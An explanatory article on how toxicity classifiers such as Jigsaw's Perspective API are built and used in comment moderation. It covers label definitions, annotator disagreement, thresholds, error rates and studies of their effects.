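# Design choices in building toxicity classifiers for online content moderation

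## What does a toxicity classifier do in a moderation system?

A toxicity classifier is a model that takes a comment and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely readers are to find the comment rude, abusive or hostile. News sites, game platforms and social networks use these scores in content moderation, the work of deciding which user contributions appear, how prominently, and what happens to the people who wrote them. The classifier only supplies the score, and the software and rules that a site builds around the model determine whether a high score leads to a warning for the writer, review by a human moderator or removal of the comment.

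The best documented case is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. An API (application programming interface) lets one program make requests of another. For example, a newspaper's comment software sends Perspective the text of a comment and receives the scores. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They found much to criticise, but warn that outsiders know so much about Perspective's failures because Jigsaw published so much, and that the volume of criticism doesn't show that closed competitors did better.

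### One comment, from definition to action

To show how Perspective worked, Jigsaw asked internet users for their views on climate change and scored the answers. Among the few that CNN (2017) printed, "Crooked science" scored relatively low. A comment that said the climate is changing for the worse and added "If you think differently you're an idiot" scored higher. Moderators could reasonably disagree about the second comment, because it takes a position on a public question and insults nobody by name, yet calls every reader who disagrees an idiot. The votes and scores for it below are made up for illustration.

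The developers of a classifier first have to write down what counts as toxic. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The climate comment probably fits that definition, but it probably would not break a narrower rule, such as one against attacks on another participant.

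The builders then show example comments to annotators, the people who label comments for training or testing. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), at least ten crowd workers rated each comment for Perspective's main model on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Suppose seven out of ten annotators call the climate comment toxic. Under majority vote, its gold label, the label the builders treat as correct, is "toxic", and the three dissenting votes are discarded. The builders could instead keep the split by training on a soft label of 0.7.

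Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. This produces statistical associations between wording and label, which the model then applies to comments that no annotator saw. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that announced Perspective, described the score as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called toxic. A new comment containing "you're an idiot" will therefore tend to score high whatever argument surrounds it. Suppose the climate comment scores 0.75.

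Rieder and Skop stress that this number expresses the likelihood of toxicity, not its severity. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a user's question on the code-sharing site GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. On this reading, a mild insult that almost everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that few people notice. Hartmann and colleagues dispute the eight-in-ten reading because, they argue, the scores do not correspond to annotator agreement or to any other real-world quantity.

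Perspective also scores several separate attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack. *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman's slide presentation of Jigsaw's work, gives the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" scores of 0.9 for toxicity, 0.4 for insult, 0.4 for profanity, 0.2 for attack on identity and 0.1 for threat. The low insult score is hard to explain, since the comment is mostly an insult. A site that screens only for threats would let this comment through, while one that uses the toxicity score would probably stop it.

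Next the site sets a threshold and acts on comments that score at or above it. Coral, whose commenting software many newsrooms use, has a default threshold of 0.8, which each newsroom can change. The climate comment passes at 0.8, but a newsroom that has lowered the threshold to 0.7 catches it, even though the model and the annotators are the same.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable comment that the system flags. Vasserman's slides include a real example in which a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82, so a site with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged it. A false negative is a toxic comment that the system misses. If the gold label for the climate comment is "toxic" and the threshold is 0.8, its score of 0.75 makes it a false negative.

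Builders summarise these errors with two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the system flags. Both depend on the threshold, and precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all comments on a site that are toxic.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a classifier for personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, the majority of annotators saw an attack in 0.9%. At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.63. Out of 10,000 such comments, about 90 would be attacks. The classifier would also flag about 90 comments, but only 57 of them would be attacks. The other 33 would be acceptable comments, and the classifier would miss 33 attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues chose the threshold so that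 the two kinds of error would cancel out, because they wanted to estimate how common attacks were. It works well for that purpose, but in a moderation system each wrongly flagged comment affects the person who wrote it, even if the total is right.

The low base rate also makes plain accuracy a poor measure, because a classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.1% of these comments correctly.

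Wulczyn and colleagues collected a second sample from around the time when Wikipedia blocked users for personal attacks, in which 16.9% of comments were attacks. Suppose the classifier caught the same share of attacks in that sample and wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable comments (0.34%). Out of 10,000 comments, it would catch about 1,065 attacks and raise only 28 false alarms, for a precision of about 97%. Precision would be higher only because attacks make up more of the sample. A newspaper can therefore learn very little about how a classifier will perform in its own comment section from the classifier's precision on a test set full of abuse.

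### What a score can trigger

**A warning before posting.** The mildest response is to warn the writer and let them decide what to post. Coral's software can notify someone whose comment scores high and offer a chance to reword it, so a false positive causes only brief irritation. Jigsaw (2021) reported that 40% of users changed their comment after such feedback in a controlled study with McClatchy, a newspaper publisher. On OpenWeb, another commenting platform, 44.7% of the commenters who edited their text replaced or removed offensive words, and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. These figures come from a press release and count edits, some of which may only have disguised an insult. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) measured the effect on offensive tweets in a randomised experiment on Twitter. Users who saw a prompt before posting wrote 6% fewer offensive tweets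 than the control group. Part of the drop came from later tweets by prompted users, and the tweets that had triggered a prompt also drew fewer offensive replies. The effect is much smaller than the 40% figure suggests, but it still amounts to many tweets on a large platform.

A classifier can set the order in which moderators review comments. Moderators at The New York Times used to review comments in the order they arrived. The Times and Jigsaw then developed a tool called Moderator, which, according to CNN, puts the comments most likely to be approved first. The climate comment would move toward the back of the queue because it contains "idiot". A person still decides whether to publish it, so a false positive need not lead to rejection. But the Times publishes comments only after review, and the discussion may well be over by the time a moderator reaches the end of the queue.

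**Bulk approval.** Moderator also has a slider that lets staff select every comment below a chosen score and act on the whole batch. One of Rieder and Skop's interviewees said this lightened the mental load of knowing that something awful might turn up at any second. The error to worry about here is the false negative, because a toxic comment with a low score reaches readers without a moderator seeing it. The climate comment, at 0.75, would stay out of the batch, and a moderator would read it individually.

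**Automatic hiding or removal.** The classifier's score alone determines, at least at first, whether a comment is hidden or removed. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies such a system on Facebook, where a classifier detects violence and incitement, a narrower target than toxicity. If a comment scores above one threshold, Facebook hides it from users unless they have changed their default settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the writer, and other users see no trace of it.

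Comments that score just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike, but Facebook treats them differently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effects of deleting and hiding comments, in data on 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, including by people other than the comment's writer. It also reduced later rule-breaking by the writer, who posted less for a while and then gradually returned to their old pace. Hiding a comment had no statistically significant effect. The estimates hold only for comments near the thresholds, where people are most likely to disagree about a comment.

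Jigsaw's research group, Conversation AI, advised against using Perspective in this way because "the models make too many errors", but the advice was not binding. According to its configuration guide, Coral's Perspective plugin rejects a comment whose score exceeds the threshold and skips the check if no score arrives within 300 milliseconds. Andrew Losowsky, the head of Coral, told Rieder and Skop that the aim was to assist human moderators, not replace them. In a 2021 press release, Jigsaw itself presented the gaming platform FACEIT as a success. FACEIT used the toxicity score to issue warnings and bans, and human moderators became involved only afterwards, if a banned player appealed. FACEIT credited the system with a 20% reduction in toxic messages.

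**A filter set by the reader.** In 2019 Jigsaw released Tune, an experimental Chrome extension that applied Perspective's models to comments on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Disqus. The reader set a dial that, according to 9to5Google, ran from hiding everything through "quiet", "medium" and "blaring" to showing everything. Engadget's *Alphabet's AI-powered Chrome extension hides toxic comments* (2019) reported that Jigsaw admitted Tune might miss some toxic comments and hide some inoffensive ones. Either mistake affected only the reader using the extension. Someone who had turned the dial down would not see the climate comment, but everyone else would, and its writer would never know it had been hidden. The store listing, Jigsaw's *Tune (experimental)*, shows 1,000 users, so either few people wanted the extension or few heard of it.

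### Where Perspective came from

The volume of comments limited how much the Times could moderate. By CNN's count, it had 14 moderators in 2017 for roughly 12,000 comments a day, or more than 800 each. It could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. Many other publishers had closed their comment sections.

Rieder and Skop trace the project's purpose to a meeting between the Conversation AI group and women targeted in Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world. The group concluded that abuse makes people stop expressing themselves, so it presented moderation as a way to protect speech. Google also had a commercial interest. Lucas Dixon, the founder of Conversation AI and a former chief scientist of Jigsaw, told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", since users might otherwise retreat into closed platforms. Hartmann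 and colleagues also cite regulatory pressure from a law Germany passed in 2017, which required platforms to remove clearly illegal content.

Two collaborations supplied much of the early data. Jigsaw's researchers worked with the Wikimedia Foundation to collect at least ten labels for each of more than 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The Times shared 16 million comments going back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions on them.

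Google and Jigsaw opened Perspective to publishers in February 2017. That June, the *New York Times* extended comments to about 25% of its articles and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year. It seems to have fallen well short of that goal. Adams (2018) reported in "New York Times", a post on Google's company blog, that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles open to comments. From a base of 10%, that makes about 30%. In Jigsaw's 2021 press release, the newspaper's community editor, Marcia Loughran, described an increase "by about a third". Loughran may have meant an increase *to* about a third, which would fit the 30% figure.

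By then Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, its highest recorded figure. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026.

### The decisions in order

A site that takes its scores from someone else's classifier controls the threshold and the action, and inherits the builder's answers to nearly everything else. A builder meets the decisions in roughly this order:

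1. What "toxic" means, both in the published definition and in the instructions that annotators read.
2. Who labels the comments.
3. Whether to settle disagreement among annotators by majority vote or to preserve it.
4. How to train the model, and what a score of 0.7 should mean.
5. How to find and repair errors that fall more heavily on some groups and languages.
6. Where to set the threshold, and whether the builder, the site or the reader sets it.
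7. What to release and document, so that others can use, check or rebuild the classifier.
8. Whether to keep a trained classifier at all, or to give a language model each comment together with a policy prompt, a written moderation rule to judge it by.

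## What does "toxic" mean in the training labels?

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". According to Rieder and Skop, the instructions for the annotators whose votes became the training labels instead covered a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this "or" lets an annotator call a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone.

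Two invented comments show the difference. In a football forum where the regulars have insulted each other for years, one of them writes, "It was 1994, you absolute muppet." Nobody leaves, so the comment isn't toxic under the public definition, but it is toxic under the annotators' instructions because rudeness is enough. In a thread where migrants without papers swap advice about landlords, someone writes, "A friendly reminder that immigration officers can read this page." The comment is polite, perhaps even kindly meant, but it could empty the thread within an hour. That effect makes it toxic under the instructions, but not under the public definition, because nothing in it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

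Each comment would probably get the same label under either wording. Without the surrounding conversation, annotators could not know that the football fans are friends or who reads the migrants' thread, so they would see an insult in the first case and a harmless notice in the second. They lack the information to predict whether a comment would make someone leave, and the obvious substitute is to judge how rude the words look.

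The wording also varied. In February 2017, Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* quoted a launch definition about comments likely to make "you" leave. Jigsaw's website later used "someone" instead. A thick-skinned annotator could answer no to the question about "you" and yes to the one about "someone" for the same comment. Jigsaw's public competition on the data-science site Kaggle used another version, which asks about "you" and requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make you leave. So the mismatch that Hartmann and colleagues describe holds for one set of instructions, and perhaps not for all. Jigsaw never fully documented its labelling, and outsiders can't tell how many labels came from each wording.

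### Why Jigsaw tied toxicity to leaving

The definition follows from Jigsaw's original worry that abuse silences people. If silence is the harm, it makes sense to define toxicity by whether a comment produces it. Jigsaw cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had chosen not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. This is decent evidence that harassment silences some bystanders, but the definition also covers an "unreasonable comment", which is a much broader category.

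Jigsaw also wanted to leave room for argument about difficult subjects. Rieder and Skop list "topic neutrality" among the project's values, on the grounds that people can discuss controversial topics in good faith. A definition based on a comment's effect on the conversation doesn't require a list of forbidden subjects or opinions.

Annotators would have learned very little from the word "toxic" alone. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups, analysed by Anna Gibson, Niall Docherty and Tarleton Gillespie. The moderators applied "toxic" to single exchanges, to people and to whole groups. One, from Mexico, linked the word to masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. A definition that mentions a reader leaving at least gives annotators something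 concrete to imagine.

### Do toxic comments drive people away?

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when toxic posts disappear from their feeds. They recruited 742 users, mostly through Twitter advertisements in July 2022, to install a browser extension, without telling them the study was about toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded activity. For the next six weeks it hid every post, comment and reply with a toxicity score above 0.3 on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 users, and hid nothing for the other 351. Most scores came from Detoxify, an open-source classifier that the company Unitary trained on Jigsaw's public data, so they roughly reflect what Jigsaw counts as toxic. Hiding 6.6% of what the platforms served cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

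Users with cleaner feeds spent less time on Facebook and YouTube, the opposite of what we would expect if toxic comments drove readers away. Their active time fell by 1.3 minutes a day (9%) on Facebook and 0.6 minutes (7%) on YouTube, with no significant change on Twitter. They also opened comment sections less often, by 24% on Facebook and 13% on Twitter, and spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media. An index combining all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. This effect is small, and it was significant only at the 10% level when the researchers clustered their standard errors by person, which is a stricter test here. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath, which is consistent with these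 results.

These results count against the claim that toxic comments, on average, make readers use a site less. They are much weaker evidence against Jigsaw's original concern. A person can spend longer reading a fight but decide not to join it, or leave one thread but stay on the site. The sample also could not include people who had already left social media because of abuse, and an average across ordinary readers would barely change if a few targets of abuse left for good.

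The experiment roughly tests the claim that toxicity keeps users quiet. If the claim were true, these users should have posted more once the extension hid toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues counted likes, posts and reposts together. The total fell slightly on Facebook, rose slightly on YouTube and did not change detectably on Twitter, and none of these effects was significant at the 5% level. So the experiment gives no sign that hiding toxic posts encouraged ordinary users to speak, but it provides little evidence about the people those posts attacked.

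The survey experiment also suggests that "toxic" covers posts that readers experience quite differently. Participants found a hateful post without swear words less entertaining than a similar neutral one, but a profane post without hatred more entertaining. There was weak evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again, and no evidence that they did for profane posts.

Who wrote the post also seems to matter. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar six-week trial with 664 people, partly funded by Jigsaw, and hid posts that Perspective scored above 0.33. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding a matching share of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from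 big accounts. The researchers attribute this to what readers can learn from even a hostile post about what the people around them are arguing about. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that treats driving people away as a property of the text.

Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a separate commercial service, omits the clause and defines "toxic" as content that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This shorter definition may also describe Perspective's labels more accurately, given what Perspective's annotators could and couldn't see.

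### Invented scales and newsroom labels

Besides rating toxicity, the annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it was profane or obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening, or an attack on someone's identity. Each question became an attribute with its own score. Jigsaw built another attribute, "severe toxicity", from the toxicity ratings rather than a separate question, to pick out "very toxic" language. The Kaggle wording defines "very toxic" as very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Hatred appears only at this top level of the scale, as if it were a stronger form of rudeness.

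Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defined each attribute in a single sentence and never explained how the attributes relate to toxicity or to each other, or whether the list is complete. It plainly isn't complete for every purpose. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) presents a dataset with labels that include condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalisation. Those labels clearly cover a patronising reply that contains no insult, which none of Perspective's attributes do. People chose both lists in advance, and a classifier trained on either will miss whatever its list omits.

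The New York Times labels, by contrast, come from the newspaper's moderators, who had been tagging comments for their own use long before anyone thought of training a model on the tags. Jigsaw used the archive that the newspaper shared to build a second family of models, which score whether a comment attacks the article's author or another commenter, and whether it is inflammatory, incoherent, spam or unsubstantial. Another model, LIKELY_TO_REJECT, gives an overall estimate of whether a Times moderator would reject the comment.

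This approach requires no theory of harm. LIKELY_TO_REJECT learns from decisions that professional moderators made about real comments, with consequences for a real publication, whereas crowd workers had to imagine the consequences. But it also absorbs the Times's own standards, which can go unnoticed. The moderators were judging comments by Times readers on Times articles, and they could reject a comment for being dull or off topic. Rieder and Skop report that other news outlets use LIKELY_TO_REJECT to promote "really high-quality discussion", and those outlets adopt the Times's idea of quality when they use the score. A local paper might welcome one-line jokes that the Times would consider unsubstantial.

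Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the newspaper, told Rieder and Skop that the tags were "not perfect". Moderators had given most of the comments they rejected the single tag "inflammatory", so the model trained on that tag learned from a catch-all category. Etim said the team would probably have used finer distinctions had it known what the tags were for.

Critics can find the assumptions behind an invented scale in its wording. The scale for Perspective's main model assumes that toxicity makes people leave a discussion, and that ten strangers can recognise it in a comment out of context. The assumptions in working labels are harder to find, because moderators made thousands of separate decisions without writing them down as rules. An invented scale is probably the safer choice for a site that wants to apply one standard to many kinds of conversation. A newsroom with a large archive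 of its own has more to gain from working labels, provided that it agrees with its moderators' decisions.

### Hate speech, incivility and illegal speech

Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as language that targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. Toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language of any kind. Most people would call "You're an idiot" toxic, but it isn't hate speech. Conversely, a calm sentence such as "People from that community simply aren't suited to responsible jobs" slanders a whole group without a rude word. An annotator might call it toxic because it is disrespectful or unreasonable, but it contains few of the verbal signs of toxicity that a classifier can usually use.

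Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. Such classifiers do respond to more than swear words, however. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example "Women are not as smart as men", which Detoxify scores at 0.63. That score was high enough to hide the sentence in their experiment, but the sentence would not be hidden at a threshold of 0.8.

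Classifiers can also make the opposite error and flag comments that contain hateful words but aren't hateful. Someone writes, "He called my neighbours vermin, and you all just laughed. Shame on you." This is counterspeech, a reply that opposes hatred, and it has to repeat the insult to object to it. A gay man who greets his friends with a word that others have used against him is reclaiming a slur. His friends hear affection, but an annotator who reads only the greeting may see abuse. The studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that classifiers label counterspeech as hateful and flag reclaimed slurs too often. Neither comment is hate speech, but whether either is *toxic* depends on which readers the definition refers to, and the word "someone" doesn't specify them.

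Justified anger is even harder to label. Suppose a resident writes to a company, "You poisoned our water and lied about it for ten years, you cowards." The comment is rude and might well make the company's spokesman leave the discussion, so it satisfies both of Jigsaw's conditions. Neither condition depends on whether the accusation is true or the anger deserved, which is one reason moral critics of civility distrust rules about tone.

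Incivility is another distinct concept, at least in political research. Zhang, Amsler and colleagues define it in *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (2025) as behaviour that violates collective norms and disrupts political cooperation. They divide it into impoliteness, violent rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions and values. A polite call to ignore an election result belongs in the last group but contains very little that a toxicity classifier would detect. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier automated research for concentrating on impoliteness or toxicity and often overlooking the other forms.

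Whether a comment is illegal depends on the law and on facts that may not appear in the comment. "The treasurer took the money" could be defamation if it is false and a public service if it is true. For a site that has to comply with a law like Germany's, a toxicity score will flag many lawful insults and miss unlawful statements made in a polite tone.

### When the score stands in for another idea

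Researchers have often used toxicity scores to measure other things, such as hate speech and incivility, because the scores were free and labeling by hand is expensive. Hartmann and colleagues do not object in principle to studies that measure toxic language and call it that, and they find it tolerable to use toxicity as a substitute if the study says so openly. They mainly criticize studies that report findings about hate speech or incivility based on toxicity scores and never mention the difference.

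*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), a study of posts by US legislators, measures incivility with a toxicity classifier and explains why. It quotes Perspective's definition of toxicity and argues that a toxicity classifier should be able to identify the markers of political incivility, since people commonly associate incivility with rudeness. It then counts every post that Detoxify scores above 0.82 as uncivil, which yields 24,242 tweets, or 0.8% of the total, from 47.1% of Democratic and 32.6% of Republican legislators. The researchers chose the cutoff after labelling some posts by hand, which is more care than many studies take, but changing the cutoff can't correct a score that ranks posts in the wrong order.

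Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), in *Incivility or Invalidity?*, checked the ranking directly. They compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding of political incivility. As Hartmann and colleagues report, the best F1 they could get at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

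F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. An F1 of 0.33 could mean, for instance, that the classifier catches half of the uncivil tweets but three of every four tweets it flags are civil. The 0.33 is the best score across all thresholds, so a different threshold would not have raised it.

For comparison, *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports an F1 of 0.63 for Perspective on randomly selected tweets. Its human annotators used Perspective's own definition of toxicity, so the score and the labels were meant to measure the same thing. The difference between incivility and toxicity may not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and 0.33, because F1 also tends to fall when the target class is rare. The 2021 paper's accuracy of 0.82 implies that at least 15% of its tweets were toxic. If incivility was rarer in the congressional sample, that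 alone would have lowered the F1. Even so, an F1 of 0.33 is too low to rely on the score when judging a single politician's tweet.

An earlier test on American news programmes also had poor results. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compares Perspective's scores with human ratings of incivility and finds a correlation of 0.51 for short segments and only 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective's scores began to rise only at about the level where the human raters considered a segment uncivil, and some clearly uncivil segments still scored low. On two of the shows, Perspective made the opposite error and flagged many segments that people had rated as civil. These errors would have made the scores unreliable for ranking programmes.

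How much this matters depends on the claim. *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, a press release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, announced a finding by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues list that finding among those that rely on the toxicity score. A trend like this can hold even if the score is inaccurate on single tweets, because errors that stay constant over the years largely cancel out when the years are compared. The trend is in doubt only if the errors changed too, for example because politicians began to swear more but remained about as hostile. Without further checking, the score can support only the claim that politicians' tweets became more toxic in Perspective's sense.

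Some researchers now define what they want to measure and have a language model apply the definition. Motte, who studies tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, keeps Perspective's score as the main measure but adds a language model with a custom definition of political toxicity that explicitly excludes respectful criticism. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses a written scale from 0 to 3, under which the model judges only the author's posture and ignores whether the claim is true. The researchers still had to decide what counts as uncivil, and under their scale profanity always raises the incivility score, even when it is aimed at nobody.

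## Who labels the comments, and how much does the choice matter?

Perspective's annotators were crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw found them through a company called Crowdflower. At least ten workers rated each comment. Before rating, they read eight examples and took a test on comments for which Jigsaw already had "correct" answers. A test like this keeps out people who click at random, but it can also keep out attentive people who disagree with Jigsaw about what counts as toxic. The remaining annotators will then seem to agree with each other more than readers in general do.

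Jigsaw published more about how many annotators it used than about who they were. By Jigsaw's count, 5,000 workers rated the toxicity of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, and 4,000 looked for personal attacks in 100,000. The make-up of the proprietary data behind the main model never became fully clear. Jigsaw did release the individual ratings for Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from a defunct news commenting platform. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw suggested at the time that weighting annotators by expertise or background could make models more accurate, but left this to future work.

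### How many annotators does a comment need?

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran a pilot to decide how many ratings to collect per comment. A hundred people rated 200 comments, and each comment received ten ratings. The researchers then checked how many ratings it took for the share calling a comment at least moderately toxic to come within 10% of the share among all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five for 78%. Further ratings added little, so they settled on five.

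This makes five look safer than it is. The running share was bound to reach its target, because the target was the average of the same ten ratings. A better question is how well a few annotators represent everyone who might have labelled the comment. If a share p of all possible annotators would call it toxic, then the share among n randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

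If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the standard error of the share estimated from annotators is 22 percentage points with five annotators, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred. A majority vote would label the comment "not toxic" 32% of the time with five annotators and 25% of the time with eleven. If only 5% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority vote of five annotators would label it "toxic" about 0.1% of the time.

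Five annotators are plenty for clear cases, but even Perspective's ten are too few to settle a comment that divides them. A builder with a fixed budget could start with a few ratings per comment and buy more only where the first ones disagree. Extra ratings reduce only the random error that comes from which annotators happen to be picked, and can't correct for a pool of annotators that differs from the people who will read the comments.

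### A survey of 17,280 people

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know how much such differences matter. To choose a word for their survey, they first asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". "Toxic" drew the widest range of answers, including threats and comments that were off topic or unconstructive. Each word had only 72 to 79 usable responses, so some of these differences reflect the answers of only a handful of people.

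For the main survey, they recruited 17,280 US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small tasks. Each participant rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five participants rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

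The other 85% includes many mild disagreements, since a single "slightly toxic" rating among four "not at all toxic" ratings was enough to count. On 7.5% of comments, Kumar and colleagues found widespread disagreement, such as two people at one end of the scale and three near the other. They had deliberately picked more comments that people were likely to disagree about, so an ordinary comment section would probably produce less disagreement.

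Participants agreed even less about *why* a comment was toxic. They could tick insult, profanity, threat, identity attack or sexual harassment. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median group of five scored 0.10. This is a risk for sites that rely on a single attribute, such as threat, because annotators may agree that a comment is toxic without agreeing on which attribute applies.

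Some groups of participants were stricter than others. With other traits held constant, the odds that LGBTQ+ participants would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. For example, if other participants called 30% of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ participants would call about 41% toxic. The odds ratio was 1.48 for people who had been targets of similar comments and 1.33 for parents, but only 1.13 for members of racial or ethnic minorities. People who had only witnessed such comments were more lenient, with a ratio of 0.78, perhaps because they had become used to them.

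The highest ratio, 1.84, was for people who considered religion very important, compared with those who considered it unimportant. Religious people and LGBTQ+ people were both stricter than average in this survey, although public debate often sets them against each other. They may well have been strict about different comments.

Kumar and colleagues also used their survey to test Perspective. Of the comments that Perspective rated at least 90% likely to be toxic, 51% had a median participant rating of "moderately toxic" or worse. The paper describes this as only about half of participants agreeing with Perspective. This measure counted a median rating of "slightly toxic" as disagreement, although Jigsaw presented the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive *any* toxicity. Lowering the cutoff to "slightly toxic" would have raised the agreement rate.

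Other errors don't depend on the cutoff. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, and none of the five participants found it toxic at all. The researchers found harmless profanity in 82% of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, and identity attacks in 39% of the 100 it underrated most.

### One threshold per person

If people disagree this much, a site could keep the classifier and give each reader a different threshold. Kumar and colleagues tried this using participants' answers about which comments they personally wanted to see. The best single threshold had an accuracy of 0.37. Choosing the best threshold for each participant raised the average to 0.68, which the researchers describe as an 86% improvement. Thresholds for demographic groups helped far less. Grouping people by age brought the largest gain, 20.6%, while grouping by political attitude or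 LGBTQ+ identity did not improve accuracy.

The 86% is much less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose thresholds to maximise F1, not accuracy, and the resulting single threshold had a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37. Together, these figures imply that it hid nearly every comment, and that participants wanted to hide only about a third of them. A filter that hid nothing would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. The researchers also seem to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 comments, which would inflate the result. The experiment does show that knowing someone's demographic group is little help in predicting which threshold that person would choose.

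### Identity and belief

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied what explains such differences. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but did not attack anyone's identity. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

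Participants' beliefs mattered far more than their race. Those who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Black participants found these posts more offensive than white participants did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Given how few participants were Black, that gap accounts for about 1% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, whereas the racist-beliefs scale accounts for about 26%.

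Part of the correlation is almost circular, because one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism and the scale measures how far people deny that racism is a problem. But this overlap also illustrates Sap and colleagues' concern that annotators are less likely to label an opinion as toxic if they share it.

The results for the other posts were weaker. More traditional participants rated swearing as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, contrary to what the researchers expected. Their second study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 participants, 571 posts and six ratings for each post. The link between racist beliefs and leniency toward anti-Black posts appeared again but was much smaller.

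Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with these ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings from participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings from those who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers call this part a pilot, and its evidence is far too limited to show that Perspective learned its standards from racist annotators.

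Jigsaw researchers Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) hired annotators by identity for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They set up three pools of Americans: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control pool who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

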